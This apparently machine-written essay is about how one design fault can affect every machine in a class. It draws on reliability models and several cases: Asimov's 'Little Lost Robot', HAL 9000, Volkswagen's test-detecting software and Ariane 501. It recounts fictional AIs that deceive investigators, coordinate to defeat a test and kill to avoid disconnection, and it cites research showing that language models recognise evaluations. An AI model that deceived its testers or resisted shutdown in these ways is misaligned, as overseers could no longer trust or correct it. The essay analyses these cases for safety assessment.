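# Guaranteeing safety across a whole class of machines when one model is defective

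## How one design fault reaches every machine

Manufacturers usually build many copies of a complicated machine. Hundreds of airliners are built to a single type design, a robotaxi company loads the same driving program into all its cars, and a robot maker ships the same controller with every robot. Machines that share a design and a software version form a *class*, and those in service, often under one operator, form a *fleet*. Factories have long checked their products one at a time for flaws such as a bad casting or a loose bolt. These checks don't catch a mistake in the shared design, which is in every copy from the first day, including copies that have never malfunctioned. So when one machine turns out to be defective, its maker and the authorities have to find out whether the rest of the class has the same defect, because that determines whether they repair one machine or stop them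 all.

### Unit faults and design faults

A *unit fault* affects one machine only. If a brake pad wears thin on one car, replacing it fixes the whole problem. Manufacture, wear, damage and tampering all produce unit faults. A *design fault* lies in the drawings or the program, so every machine made from them has it. Bauranov (2026), in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, gives the example of the Chevrolet Cobalt's ignition switch. Every Cobalt had the same faulty switch because the cars came off the same production lines with the same parts. Fitting a new switch of the same design would not fix the fault.

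The international safety standard IEC 61508 makes nearly the same division under other names. *Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, describes the standard's two categories as random hardware faults and systematic faults, which include software faults. The distinction is a little blurred in practice, because a bad batch of steel can put the same crack into several hundred cars without any error in the design.

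Software has only design faults, as long as every copy matches the original. The US Food and Drug Administration's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) traces the vast majority of software problems to errors in design and development. A program does not wear out, and manufacturing it means copying it. A manufacturer can check each copy against the original, and thousands of copies will work exactly alike, so the hard part is getting the original right. Benner and Arndt, in *How the NRC modernized its digital I&C infrastructure*, make the same point about nuclear safety systems, where the real manufacturing step is the coding and the same code then goes into every backup channel. However, a copy has a unit fault if somebody alters it, or if a failing memory chip or an interrupted update corrupts it, even if it still reports the same version number as the other copies.

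A design fault in software can stay hidden for years because programs branch, executing different commands for different inputs. FDA warned that a defect on a seldom-used branch may not surface until long after the product reaches the market, and may then cause a failure without warning. Bauranov describes a case in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a hit-and-run driver threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from the company Cruise. The robotaxi braked but ran her over. Its software did not detect her underneath the car and began to pull over, dragging her 20 feet. Nothing in Bauranov's account points to a broken part. Any other car with that software would presumably have done the same in that situation, but the situation is so rare that a fleet could drive for a long time without encountering it.

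### What the copies have in common

Reliability engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when several machines or parts fail from one shared cause. Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that the field still has no generally accepted definition after almost five decades, though most definitions require the failures to happen at the same time or close together. The stricter definitions exclude cascades, in which the first failure causes the next.

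The shared cause has two elements, which Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, separates by the question each answers. The root cause explains why an item failed. The coupling factor explains why several did. To look for coupling factors is to look for similarities, and Rausand's list includes the same design, the same hardware and software, the same maintenance staff, the same procedures and the same location. In a class of computer-controlled machines, four shared things deserve separate attention:

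- Design and software are common to the class by definition. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has worried for decades about plants in which identical digital systems control the main safety equipment and its backups, since one programming error could disable them together. NRC staff regard this as less of a concern with older analog equipment, which does not rely on software.
- A remote service may supply maps, dispatching or human assistance to the whole fleet. If it stops, machines without any fault of their own lose it at the same moment. Rausand places losses of this sort, such as a power failure or the breakdown of shared equipment, among the common causes that an analyst should model explicitly.
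- Secret keys are the codes with which a machine checks that a command or an update is genuine. If the manufacturer stores one key in every unit, a person who extracts it from a single machine may be able to command the rest.
- A learned model is a neural network whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of hand-written rules. Its copies share its mistakes just as copies of an ordinary program do, but an engineer usually cannot point to a faulty line and correct it.

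Keys differ from the other couplings because an adversary can choose when they fail. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two staff members of the US Federal Reserve System, shows how this affects an attacker's incentives when AI agents share one model. If the attacker's gain grows with the number of copies but the resources needed for the attack do not, a larger fleet is a more attractive target.

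### The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose that a fleet has 1,000 machines and that each fails on a given day with probability 1/1,000. The expected number of failures is 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1, and this holds whether the machines fail independently or all from one shared cause. The average conceals almost everything that matters to the people near the machines:

| On a given day | Independent failures | One shared cause |
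|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of no failure | 37% | 99.9% |
| Probability of exactly one failure | 37% | 0 |
| Probability that all 1,000 fail | 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average failures over the worst 1% of days | about 4 | 100 |

If machines fail independently, their operator needs a tow truck and a few spare machines. If the failures share a cause, the operator waits an average of 1,000 days before anything goes wrong, then loses the whole fleet in a morning. Several months without a failure are therefore much weaker evidence of safety when failures share a cause.

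Growth makes the contrast sharper. Nagaraj and Lee write the harm from machine *k* as *L*ₖ = *a*ₖ*J* + *ξ*ₖ, where *ξ*ₖ is the machine's own independent harm, with mean *μ*, and *J* is a common shock of size *M* that strikes with probability *p*. The number *a*ₖ measures how exposed the machine is to the shock, and averages one. They then take the average harm per machine over the worst fraction 1 − *τ* of outcomes and let the fleet grow without limit. If the shock is no more probable than 1 − *τ*, the result tends to

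*Mp*/(1 − *τ*) + *μ*.

Only the independent part of the harm averages out across a fleet. With *M* = 1, *p* = 1/1,000, *τ* = 0.99 and no independent harm, the formula gives 0.1, meaning that over the worst 1% of days, a tenth of the fleet fails on average, however large the fleet is. In a fleet of a million machines, that is 100,000 failures, compared with about 1,080 if they failed independently. The theorem is related to older results about loan portfolios, in which a bank can spread the risk of individual defaults but not the risk of a recession. It doesn't depend on anything specific to AI agents. Nagaraj and Lee stress that the numerical parameters in their paper are illustrative.

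Rausand distinguishes complete failures, the extreme case in which every item in a group fails, from partial ones. In Rausand's example, rising humidity in a room makes all the gas detectors there more likely to fail, but the failures may be far apart in time. Machines with a common design fault often behave like the detectors, because each fails when it happens to encounter the situation that triggers the fault. They fail together when they also share the trigger, such as a calendar date, a bad message from a server or a power cut across a city.

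The same reasoning governs backups inside one machine. Engineers add redundancy, meaning a second unit that can do the job if the first fails, and the gain depends on the two not failing together. K. N. Fleming introduced the most widely used correction in 1975, the *beta-factor model*. It splits the failure rate *λ* of a unit into an independent part and a shared part:

*λ* = (1 − *β*)*λ* + *βλ*,

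where *β* is the fraction of a unit's failures that come from a shared cause. For a fixed period in which one unit fails with probability *q*, the probability that both units fail is then approximately

[(1 − *β*)*q*]² + *βq*.

With *q* = 0.0001, two independent units would fail together with probability 0.0001² = 0.00000001, or one in a hundred million. In the beta-factor model with *β* = 5%, the independent term is about 0.000000009 and the shared term is 0.000005, so the total is about one in 200,000. The shared fraction makes a double failure about 500 times more likely. A third identical unit hardly helps because, as Rausand and Lundteigen point out, a shared cause in this model always disables every unit, so the shared term stays at 0.000005.

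The weak point is *β* itself, which engineers estimate from operating data where they have any, and otherwise from expert judgement or checklists. The checklist in IEC 61508 has 37 questions and yields values between 0.5% and 5% for the computers that make safety decisions, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the valves or switches that act on those decisions. Humphreys's older list, from 1987, yields values between 0.1% and 30%. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the scores in the IEC list look arbitrary and come without explanation. For the two units above, Humphreys's range would put the probability of a double failure anywhere between about one in ten million and one in 33,000, and even the lower figure is some ten times what it would be if the units failed independently.

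Software fits the model badly. According to *Random versus Systematic Failures*, an article by the safety consultancy exida, the committee behind the functional safety standards decided to include random failures in failure-rate calculations and exclude systematic ones. A *β* of 5% therefore does not estimate how often two copies of a program share a bug. They always share it, and both fail if both receive the input that triggers it. Even separately written programs have some mistakes in common, though fewer.

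When NRC analysts assess a deficiency in one component, they raise both that component's failure probability in their risk model and the probability that the same deficiency affects its redundant counterparts. In the NRC's experience, the second adjustment often accounts for a substantial part of the risk.

### Sampling units and sampling situations

Factory inspection works well against unit faults. If 5% of the machines in a large class have a bad weld, an inspector who opens 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The method weakens as the fault becomes rarer. If one machine in a class of 1,000 is bad, the same 60 inspections have a 6% chance of finding it. The method fails against a design fault because the inspector compares each machine with its drawings, and a machine with a design fault matches them.

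A tester looking for design faults has to vary the situation. Suppose 100 copies of a robotaxi drive through the same junction, in the same light, with the same pedestrian stepping out at the same moment. If the software is deterministic, meaning that equal inputs always give equal outputs, either all 100 will stop or none will, and the tester will learn no more than from a single car. Real copies differ slightly, so the tester learns slightly more from 100 runs than from one. By a standard statistical formula, *n* results with a correlation *ρ* between them carry as much information as *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] independent results. With *n* = 100 and *ρ* = 0.95, the 100 runs carry as much information as about 1.05 independent tests.

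The small differences have several sources. Koopman and Wagner, in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, point to nondeterministic algorithms, which make a test impossible to repeat exactly. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, ran into the problem with a simulator for a self-driving golf cart. Execution timing changed from run to run, so they could not repeat a test even with the same software.

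Their laboratory trials also exposed a fault that had not appeared in the simulator. They placed the real cart on rollers, facing a panel with a printed picture of the back of a car. The cart's object-recognition network often classified the whole panel as a bed, probably because of the white space around the picture. Testing a hundred more carts in the simulator would be unlikely to have exposed this fault, because it took an unfamiliar object to reveal it. What looks like one situation may also be several. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* mentions that the hour can greatly change how a self-driving car handles one and the same piece of road, possibly because of the angle of the sun.

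### The benefits of uniformity

A mixed fleet is not obviously better. If 1,000 machines ran 1,000 different programs, a single bug would never make them all fail at once, but nobody could test the whole fleet, and a lesson from one machine would be of little use for the next.

Because the machines are identical, the same repair works on all of them. After the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, Airbus replaced the speed probes by hand on every one of its A330 and A340 aircraft. A software repair is far faster when the manufacturer can send an *over-the-air update*, which is new software delivered by radio without a workshop visit. Bauranov puts the difference between such an update and grounding hundreds of airliners at orders of magnitude. According to exida, the people who wrote the standards used to think a change could fix a systematic failure permanently, unlike replacing a worn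 brake pad, since the new pad also wears out.

But an update that repairs every machine can also carry a new mistake to every machine. The FDA analysed 3,140 medical device recalls made between 1992 and 1998 and attributed 242 to software. In 192 of those (79%), the defect was introduced by a change made after the software was first produced and distributed. These figures show that a corrected program needs testing as a whole, which the FDA asks for even after a small change. The figures are old, and they don't show that most changes do harm, because a harmless change never leads to a recall.

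Learned models are a stronger example of this, because retraining adjusts the whole network at once. Bloomfield and colleagues trained a network to tell normal computer traffic from attacks, then retrained it with twice as much data and tested both versions on 170,603 cases. Accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but the retrained network got 784 cases wrong that the earlier version had got right. A fleet owner who installs such an update gets a model that is better on average but introduces the same new faults to every machine.

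Like a repair, a mathematical proof about a program applies to every faithful copy of it, so a larger fleet requires no more proof work. Every hour that any machine spends in service is also evidence about the common design. If 1,000 machines each work eight hours a day, they gather 8,000 hours of experience daily, which would take one machine more than two and a half years. Those hours count in full only for the version that ran them, so after an update the engineers have to argue that the old evidence still applies.

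### What a guarantee can mean

People use the word "guarantee" for at least three things when they talk about the safety of a class, including proofs and statistical bounds. A *proof* establishes that a stated property holds in every case that a mathematical description covers, for instance that a controller never orders a turn towards an obstacle. However, the description may omit something that happens on a real road. A *statistical bound* comes from testing or service and has the form "with 95% confidence, the machines fail less than once in so many hours". It allows for some failures, and it holds only if the tested situations resemble those that the machines will meet. FDA acknowledges that a developer cannot test forever, that it is hard to know how much evidence is enough, and that validation is largely a matter of reaching a level of confidence.

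An authority's *approval* is a decision that may rest on both proofs and statistics. Under *type approval*, which aviation calls type certification, the authority examines a design before sale, and its approval then covers every copy that conforms to the design. The US Federal Aviation Administration can also act later by issuing airworthiness directives, which define an unsafe condition and require each operator to show that it has resolved it in its own fleet. The United States regulates road vehicles differently. Bauranov writes that the autonomous-vehicle industry certifies itself, and that the road safety regulator can identify a defect in vehicles of one design and compel a *recall*, the manufacturer's formal duty to report and remedy a safety defect in all affected products. He considers this adequate for parts such as ignition switches but too narrow for unsafe driving behaviour,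 which may recur in another company's cars.

Latent defects can survive all of these procedures. NRC staff accept in their guidance on digital safety systems (NRC, 2024) that a design defect may remain undetected despite verification, validation and testing, until an unexpected stress or plant condition triggers it in several redundant parts at once. A guarantee for the class also covers an individual machine only if the machine works within its *operating domain* (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the manufacturer or the authority has cleared it) and is a faithful copy. A proof about the approved program does not apply to a robot in which somebody has changed that program.

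## Finding one altered robot among identical ones: Asimov's "Little Lost Robot"

In Isaac Asimov's short story "Little Lost Robot", published in 1947 and reprinted in *I, Robot* (1950), investigators search for one altered robot among 62 unaltered ones. The robots look alike, have no serial numbers and answer questions in the same way, so the investigators have to find the altered one by experiment. Their first three attempts fail, for reasons that also apply to real machines, such as the roughly 11 million Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests.

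### Why twelve robots had a weaker First Law

Asimov's robots obey three built-in laws. The First Law forbids a robot to harm a person, or to stand by while a person comes to harm. The Second Law makes it obey orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third makes it protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others.

The story takes place on Hyper Base, an asteroid station where physicists working on a new space drive sometimes have to stand in a field of gamma rays. A short exposure is harmless, but the base's first robots ran in to pull them out anyway, reasoning that a man might forget the time and stay too long. In a weak field the robot reached him and interrupted the work, while in a stronger one the radiation destroyed its brain on the way. Strict orders to keep out made no difference, because the First Law outranks the Second. EBSCO's reference article on Asimov's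 book calls this a "too-sensitive first law". It was a design fault that made every ordinary robot too cautious.

The manufacturer, US Robots, worked around this by building twelve robots of its NS-2 model, nicknamed Nestors, with only the first half of the First Law. They may not harm anyone, but they don't have to prevent harm from other sources. The government insisted on secrecy because its only defence of robots to a hostile public was that the First Law is unbreakable. So the company left the serial numbers off all its NS-2s and delivered the altered ones in batches with normal ones.

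One of the altered robots, Nestor 10, kept pestering a tired physicist, Gerald Black, until he swore at it and told it to lose itself. It obeyed by hiding among 62 normal NS-2s on a cargo ship waiting at the base to deliver them elsewhere. When the staff counted the robots again, there were 63. Nestor 10 had been at the base for only a month and showed no wear, and all 63 robots denied having worked there.

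Susan Calvin, the company's chief psychologist, wants to destroy all 63 robots without testing them. Her colleague Peter Bogert, a mathematician, objects that they cost $30,000 each, or $1.89 million together. Calvin fears that the remaining half of the First Law won't protect people without the missing half. An altered robot could drop a heavy weight above a person without breaking the law, because it would know that it was fast enough to catch the weight in time. Once the weight was falling, the robot could decide not to catch it, since the weakened law doesn't forbid inaction. Bogert thinks this is far-fetched, but he agrees to help her look for the altered robot.

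### The interviews and the first two experiments

Calvin starts by interviewing the robots one at a time, which takes five hours. She asks each the same questions in the same neutral tone, with a hidden recorder running. Every robot denies having worked at the base, and nothing in Nestor 10's manner shows that it alone is lying. Bogert goes through the recordings, listing odd word choices and plotting the delay before each reply, and finds only ordinary variation. He would like to use finer methods, but they need a computer and he fears a leak. Calvin doesn't want them anyway, because she is looking for an unmistakable difference and would sooner destroy every robot than act on a small irregularity in a graph.

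The first experiment tests the First Law. A man sits in a chair, a heavy weight falls towards him, and a beam of force knocks it aside at the last moment. The robots watch from 63 wooden stalls, and a photocell five feet in front of each one records its movement. A normal robot has to run forward, even after several drops have taught it that the man is in no danger. Nestor 10 doesn't have to. Bogert hopes the first drop will surprise it and make it start late. Instead it runs forward with the others all ten times, and its reaction times shorten with practice just as theirs do. The test fails because it leaves Nestor 10 free to copy them. In people, a deliberate movement is much slower than a reflex, but Asimov's robots make both at about the same speed, so there is no delay to measure.

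Calvin designs the second experiment so that Nestor 10 can't copy the others. Workers lay high-voltage cables between the stalls and the chair, and she tells the robots that touching the cables will kill them, although a relay would actually cut the current in time. A normal robot should still run to save the person in the chair, because the First Law outranks the Third. Nestor 10, which has no duty to rescue anyone and no order to move, should have to stay seated to protect itself. This design is much better than the first because it leaves neither kind of robot a choice. However, all 63 robots stay seated when the weight falls.

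Calvin questions them again, and robot after robot explains that if it died on the cables, it could not save the man and would not be there to save somebody else later. One of the robots had suggested this when they talked the night before, but none of them can say which. Calvin concludes that Nestor 10, unable to act as the normal robots would, had persuaded them to act as it would.

Blum (2016), in *Robots, Slaves, and the Paradox of the Human Condition*, observes that Nestor 10 deals with its commander but also acts as one of a group of similar beings, and keeps track of where the others are. Blum is writing about slavery and human nature, but the remark explains what went wrong with the experiment. A single conversation had settled in advance how all 63 robots would respond, so the experiment did not give 63 separate results. Calvin asks the general in charge, Kallner, to house the robots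 apart, but he says he has nowhere to put them. Soon afterwards Black finds fresh scratches on the inside of the lock that holds them on the ship.

### Why the suspicion stays at one in 63

Before any test, each robot is equally suspect, so the probability that a given one is Nestor 10 is 1/63, or about 1.6%. Expressed as odds, this is 1 to 62. A new observation changes the odds by a factor that statisticians call the *likelihood ratio*:

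likelihood ratio = P(observation if the robot is altered) / P(observation if the robot is normal)

new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

In the first experiment, a normal robot always runs forward. Nestor 10 has decided to run too, so the ratio is 1/1 = 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 62 even if the drop is repeated ten times.

A late start, which Bogert hoped to catch, would still have left doubt about which robot was altered. Suppose an altered robot hesitates at the first drop half the time and a normal one once in a hundred times. A robot that hesitates then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and its odds of being the altered one rise to 50 to 62, a probability of 45%. If none of the other 62 hesitates, the probability rises to about 61%. Calvin would still have a 39% chance of destroying the wrong robot and letting the right one leave on the ship. To be 99% sure of a robot from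 its own behaviour alone, she needs a likelihood ratio of 99 × 62 = 6,138. Her impatience with small irregularities in graphs is therefore reasonable.

Susan Calvin has one advantage that a factory inspector rarely has: she knows from the count that exactly one robot is altered. But an experiment can't help her if all 63 robots do the same thing. They all ran in the first experiment and all sat still in the second, so the probability that any given robot was the altered one stayed at 1/63. If the second experiment had gone to plan, a single drop of the weight would have identified the altered robot, because it would have sat still while the other 62 ran.

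As long as the ratio is 1, destroying only some of the robots makes little sense. Destroying any one of the 63 robots on the ship costs $30,000 and removes 1/63 of the risk. If Nestor 10's escape would do more than 63 × $30,000 = $1.89 million of damage, they are all worth destroying; otherwise, none is. Destroying 31 would leave a 51% chance that Nestor 10 was among the remaining 32. Calvin and Bogert disagree about what to do because they disagree about how dangerous an altered robot is.

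### The last test

Calvin then stops looking for signs of the weakened law and asks how else Nestor 10 differs from the rest. During its month at the base, the technicians taught it physics. NS-2s leave the factory able to learn physics but with no knowledge of it. This omission was also for secrecy, since people working with normal Nestors elsewhere might have wondered why the robots knew it.

Bogert suggests a quick quiz on the wavelengths of gamma rays. Calvin refuses, because Nestor 10 could easily pretend not to know the answers, and the questions would warn it of what was coming. She needs a situation in which it uses its knowledge without noticing that this sets it apart.

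Bogert sees each robot alone and tells it that a man will soon be in danger behind a field of gamma rays, which would destroy a robot at once. He says that the robot may as well stay where it is if it detects such radiation, but should go to the man's aid if there is no dangerous radiation. Each robot then goes straight to its stall without a chance to talk to the others. Calvin sits in the chair herself because she expects the decisive movement to be very brief, and she has every robot filmed in case she misses it. When the weight falls, one robot takes two steps and stops.

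The radiation was infrared, which is ordinary heat. A normal NS-2 can detect radiation but can't identify the type, so the 62 normal robots took it for the gamma rays they had heard about and stayed put. Nestor 10 recognised it as harmless and assumed the others did too. It expected them all to run, so it set off to avoid standing out. A fraction of a second later, it remembered that the others couldn't identify the radiation. It then tried to attack Calvin, and Black disabled it with real gamma rays.

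The trick depended on Nestor 10 making a mistake about what the other robots knew. If it had stopped to think about that, it would have stayed in its seat. Suppose Nestor 10 had a one-half chance of making this mistake, and a normal robot would move once in 10,000 such trials. The likelihood ratio for a robot that moved would then be 5,000, and the probability that it was Nestor 10 would be about 99%. But there would also be an even chance that no robot moved, which would leave each one with a 1/63 probability of being Nestor 10 and might put Nestor 10 on its guard. Calvin admits afterwards that she kept the plan from the general because she wasn't certain it would work.

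### HAL 9000 and the record of its series

In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Stanley Kubrick's 1968 film and Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same year, the crew know which machine they are worried about and have to decide whether the good record of its series clears it. The machine is HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship Discovery on its voyage to Jupiter. In a television interview that Filmsite's *2001* transcribes, HAL claims that no 9000 computer has ever made a mistake. It later predicts that the AE-35 unit, part of the ship's antenna, will fail within 72 hours. The astronaut Dave Bowman replaces the unit, examines the old one and finds nothing wrong with it. Mission Control compares HAL's prediction with the results of a twin 9000 computer on Earth and reports that HAL is wrong. HAL blames the discrepancy on human error, which it says caused all earlier ones too.

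The 9000 series' record can't settle this argument, because HAL's twin belongs to the same series and the record is as good a reason to believe the twin as to believe HAL. The two computers disagree about the same part, so unless somebody gave them different data, at least one 9000 has now made a mistake. If people always blame discrepancies on human error, the series will keep a perfect record however often its computers are wrong.

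Mission Control's twin computer helps detect a fault in one machine, but it is a poor check for a design fault because both would share it. When the two disagree, the machines or their inputs must differ in some way, such as a damaged component or a different set of instructions.

HAL proposes a better test, putting the old part back and waiting for it to fail. If it's still working after 72 hours, HAL was wrong. Bowman thinks HAL would hardly suggest this unless it was confident. His colleague Frank Poole replies that HAL may be wrong without knowing it. Poole also remarks that HAL controls every part of the ship's operation, but only as a reason to disconnect HAL if it proves faulty. The test depends on equipment that HAL controls. When Poole goes out to reinstall the part, HAL kills him with one of the ship's pods.

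Sources disagree about what was wrong with HAL. According to LitCharts' study guide to *2001*, the chief programmer on Earth in the novel reports a fault in HAL's prediction circuit. Machine Vision UiB recounts that HAL cuts off the call and announces that the antenna part has failed. Another explanation attributes the problem to HAL's orders. Only HAL knows the mission's real purpose, and it has instructions to hide this from the two astronauts. Mind Matters (2026), in a commentary on the sequel, notes that the order to keep a secret was so destructive because HAL's creator had built it to be completely open with the crew. The commentary also finds a hint of a fledgling conscience in Clarke's first book.

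Whether a bad circuit or its orders caused HAL's breakdown matters a great deal for the other 9000s. If a circuit failed, the fault is confined to HAL and the others can carry on working. If the orders caused it, any 9000 with the same orders would presumably break down too, and the series has a design fault that nobody had triggered before. The series' spotless record would not rule out such a fault. If the 9000s had worked for 100,000 hours without an error, but never under orders to deceive their users, none of those hours would be relevant to HAL's mission. The twin would not reveal the fault either, because it has no crew to deceive.

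A class record is good evidence about one machine if that machine shares the others' design, software, instructions and type of work, and if somebody would have noticed and reported their failures. In "Little Lost Robot", Bogert relies on a class record when he tells Calvin that the altered Nestors have worked at the base for nine months without trouble. Twelve robots over nine months make at most 108 robot-months, and the true figure is lower because several arrived late. Nothing suggests that anyone had told one to lose itself before. The record is also incomplete. Black and his colleagues found the Nestors annoying, and slow when the men were in a hurry, but they never complained to the general, partly because they didn't want to lose the robots.

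### Volkswagen's diesel software

Nestor 10 behaves normally under observation because it is trying to stay hidden. A real machine can do the same without intending to if its programmers write software that detects the test. On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of selling about 482,000 diesel cars in the United States with such software. The company soon put the worldwide number at about 11 million.

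In the official laboratory test, a car's driven wheels turn on rollers through a fixed, publicly known sequence of speeds, and nobody needs to steer. According to the EPA's notice, the engine software detected the test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. It then ran the emissions controls at full strength. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

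Official approval covered every Volkswagen of the design, and all of them could pass the test. An inspector who suspected a bad batch could have tested a thousand cars picked at random and found nothing. Clean cars and cars with the cheating software pass with the same probability, close to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a thousand passes don't change the odds. Calvin could look for a robot that differed from the others, but the Volkswagen cars were all alike, so an inspector had to compare their behaviour in one situation with their behaviour in another.

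Researchers at West Virginia University made that comparison almost by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation had asked them to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. The two Volkswagens emitted 5 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, depending on the car and the route, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. In December 2014, Volkswagen recalled its cars for a software change meant to fix the problem. Californian regulators then tested the new version with their own cycle, which repeated one part of the standard test several times, and found that emissions rose. Volkswagen admitted the deception after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models.

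Like Calvin, the regulators succeeded by removing the cue that distinguished the test from the normal situation. A week after its accusation, the EPA warned manufacturers that it might test any car under unannounced conditions. The European Union has required on-road emissions tests for new types of car since 2017.

Before the Volkswagen case, in 1998, seven makers of heavy diesel engines settled a US government case over about 1.3 million engines, whose computers kept emissions within the limit in the laboratory but switched to a dirtier, fuel-saving setting in steady motorway driving. In these cases somebody had written the rule that recognised the test, so an investigator with the code could look for it. A neural network may learn to recognise tests during training. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading language models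 distinguished test transcripts from real use well above chance, though less reliably than people did. This makes a good test result harder to interpret, though it doesn't mean that the models behaved worse outside tests.

### Comparing the programs themselves

A real investigator would probably start with the robots' software. Engineers can calculate a program's *cryptographic hash*, a short code that changes if even one character is altered, and compare it with the approved version's hash. They need to read each robot's memory with their own equipment, because a robot with altered software may report a false hash. Nobody in the story proposes anything similar, although a month of physics lessons should have left traces in Nestor 10's memory. Serial numbers alone would have been enough to find it, but the company had left them off to protect its secret.

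The same check would be less useful in the other two cases. HAL's program may well match its twin's exactly, and the engineers would see a difference only if they also compared the two computers' orders. Volkswagen's own reference copy contained the cheating software, so every car would have matched it.

Asimov is more realistic about the people. Kallner wants to keep the secret and resume the work, and threatens Calvin with prison if she makes the matter public. Bogert's analysis confirms that the altered robots are less stable, but he won't show it to her because he doesn't want to give her an argument for destroying the normal ones. She accuses him of protecting his promotion.

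Most published criticism of the story addresses subjects other than engineering. LitCharts' *Little Lost Robot*, a study guide, places the last test under the theme of human superiority and control. Blum stresses that the Three Laws are fiction and that Asimov never meant them as rules for real machines. He comes closest to an engineering point in a footnote, where he says that the missing half of the First Law is only part of the problem and that the plot is about the incompleteness of the rules themselves.

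The second experiment supports him. The 62 normal robots had the full First Law, yet they sat still while a weight fell towards a man because another robot had given them a plausible reason to. That is a weakness in the standard design, and presumably in every NS-2 the company sold. At the end, Calvin has the eleven remaining altered Nestors destroyed, treating the fault in one as a fault in all twelve. The 62 normal robots leave on the ship, and nobody checks whether they still believe what Nestor 10 told them.

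## Backups that fail together: Ariane 501 and the Knight–Leveson experiment

A backup computer that runs the same program as the main one protects against broken parts but not against mistakes in the program. The first Ariane 5 rocket carried such a backup and lost both computers within about a twentieth of a second. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested an obvious remedy, which is to have separate teams write the programs. They compared 27 versions of one program and found that two or more failed on the same input about ten times as often as they would have by chance.

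### The loss of Ariane 501

Ariane 501 took off from Kourou, French Guiana, on 4 June 1996 and broke up about half a minute later. It steered using two inertial reference systems, each with gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer to work out which way the rocket was pointing and how it was moving. The two units had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it so that the rocket's main computer could switch over at once.

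The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the conversion of a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The number was the horizontal bias, a value that each unit calculated and that depends on the rocket's horizontal speed. When it grew too large, the conversion caused an error and the unit's processor shut down. The backup stopped first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit's last output was a diagnostic pattern. The main computer read this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the airflow, the boosters broke away and the self-destruct system went off as intended.

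By then the calculation served no purpose. It belonged to a routine that aligns the unit while the rocket is on the ground. On the older Ariane 4, engineers let the routine run for about 40 seconds into the flight, so that they could restart a countdown halted in its last few seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the project kept the software as it was. The board presumes that people thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

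The routine had worked on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster, so the horizontal bias passed the limit before the routine switched off. As with the HAL 9000 series, a good record on one kind of mission was little evidence that the system would work on another.

### A design for broken hardware

The engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables whose conversion might fail. They protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80% and had reasoned that these values were either physically limited or far from the limit. The board found no sign that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

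The specification also ordered the processor to shut down after any error. The board blames this on the Ariane programme's habit of considering only random hardware failures. If a chip breaks in one of two units, switching that unit off is sensible, because the other is almost certainly healthy. But if the error is in the program they share, the other unit is about to fail or has already failed. On Ariane 501 the rule switched off two units that had no physical fault. A third identical unit would have stopped too, as the beta-factor model predicts for any shared cause.

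Identical programs don't always fail together, however. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) cite the records of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. The pair survived 82% of software failures, because many bugs appear only in a particular internal state and the copies were rarely in the same state. Ariane's two units lacked this protection because they measured the same movement at the same moment.

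The supplier tested the unit's resistance to the physical conditions of flight beyond what Ariane 5 required, but nobody tested it with the signals of an Ariane 5 countdown and ascent. Engineers also ran many simulations of the complete flight, but with software stand-ins for both units. They had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992, partly because the simulator could not produce precise enough signals. The board accepts that such reasons were technically valid, but would have given up some accuracy to test the system as a whole. After the accident, simulations using the unit's software and the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

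The board recommended switching the alignment routine off at lift-off and including trajectory data in specifications and tests. It also wanted sensors to keep sending their best estimate after an error instead of stopping. More generally, it proposed assuming that software is faulty until it is shown to be correct, rather than the reverse.

A backup with a separately written program might have saved the rocket, because another team could easily have protected the horizontal bias or stored it in a larger format. But a team working from the same specification would have had the same instructions to keep aligning after lift-off and to shut down after an error, and it would also have lacked the rocket's trajectory.

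### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*N-version programming* means writing several versions of a program separately, running them side by side and taking a majority vote. The broader term *design diversity* covers any use of different designs for the same job. If versions fail independently, two that each fail on one input in 1,000 would fail together on one in a million. Some supporters hoped that this would reduce the need for thorough testing, and one suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers.

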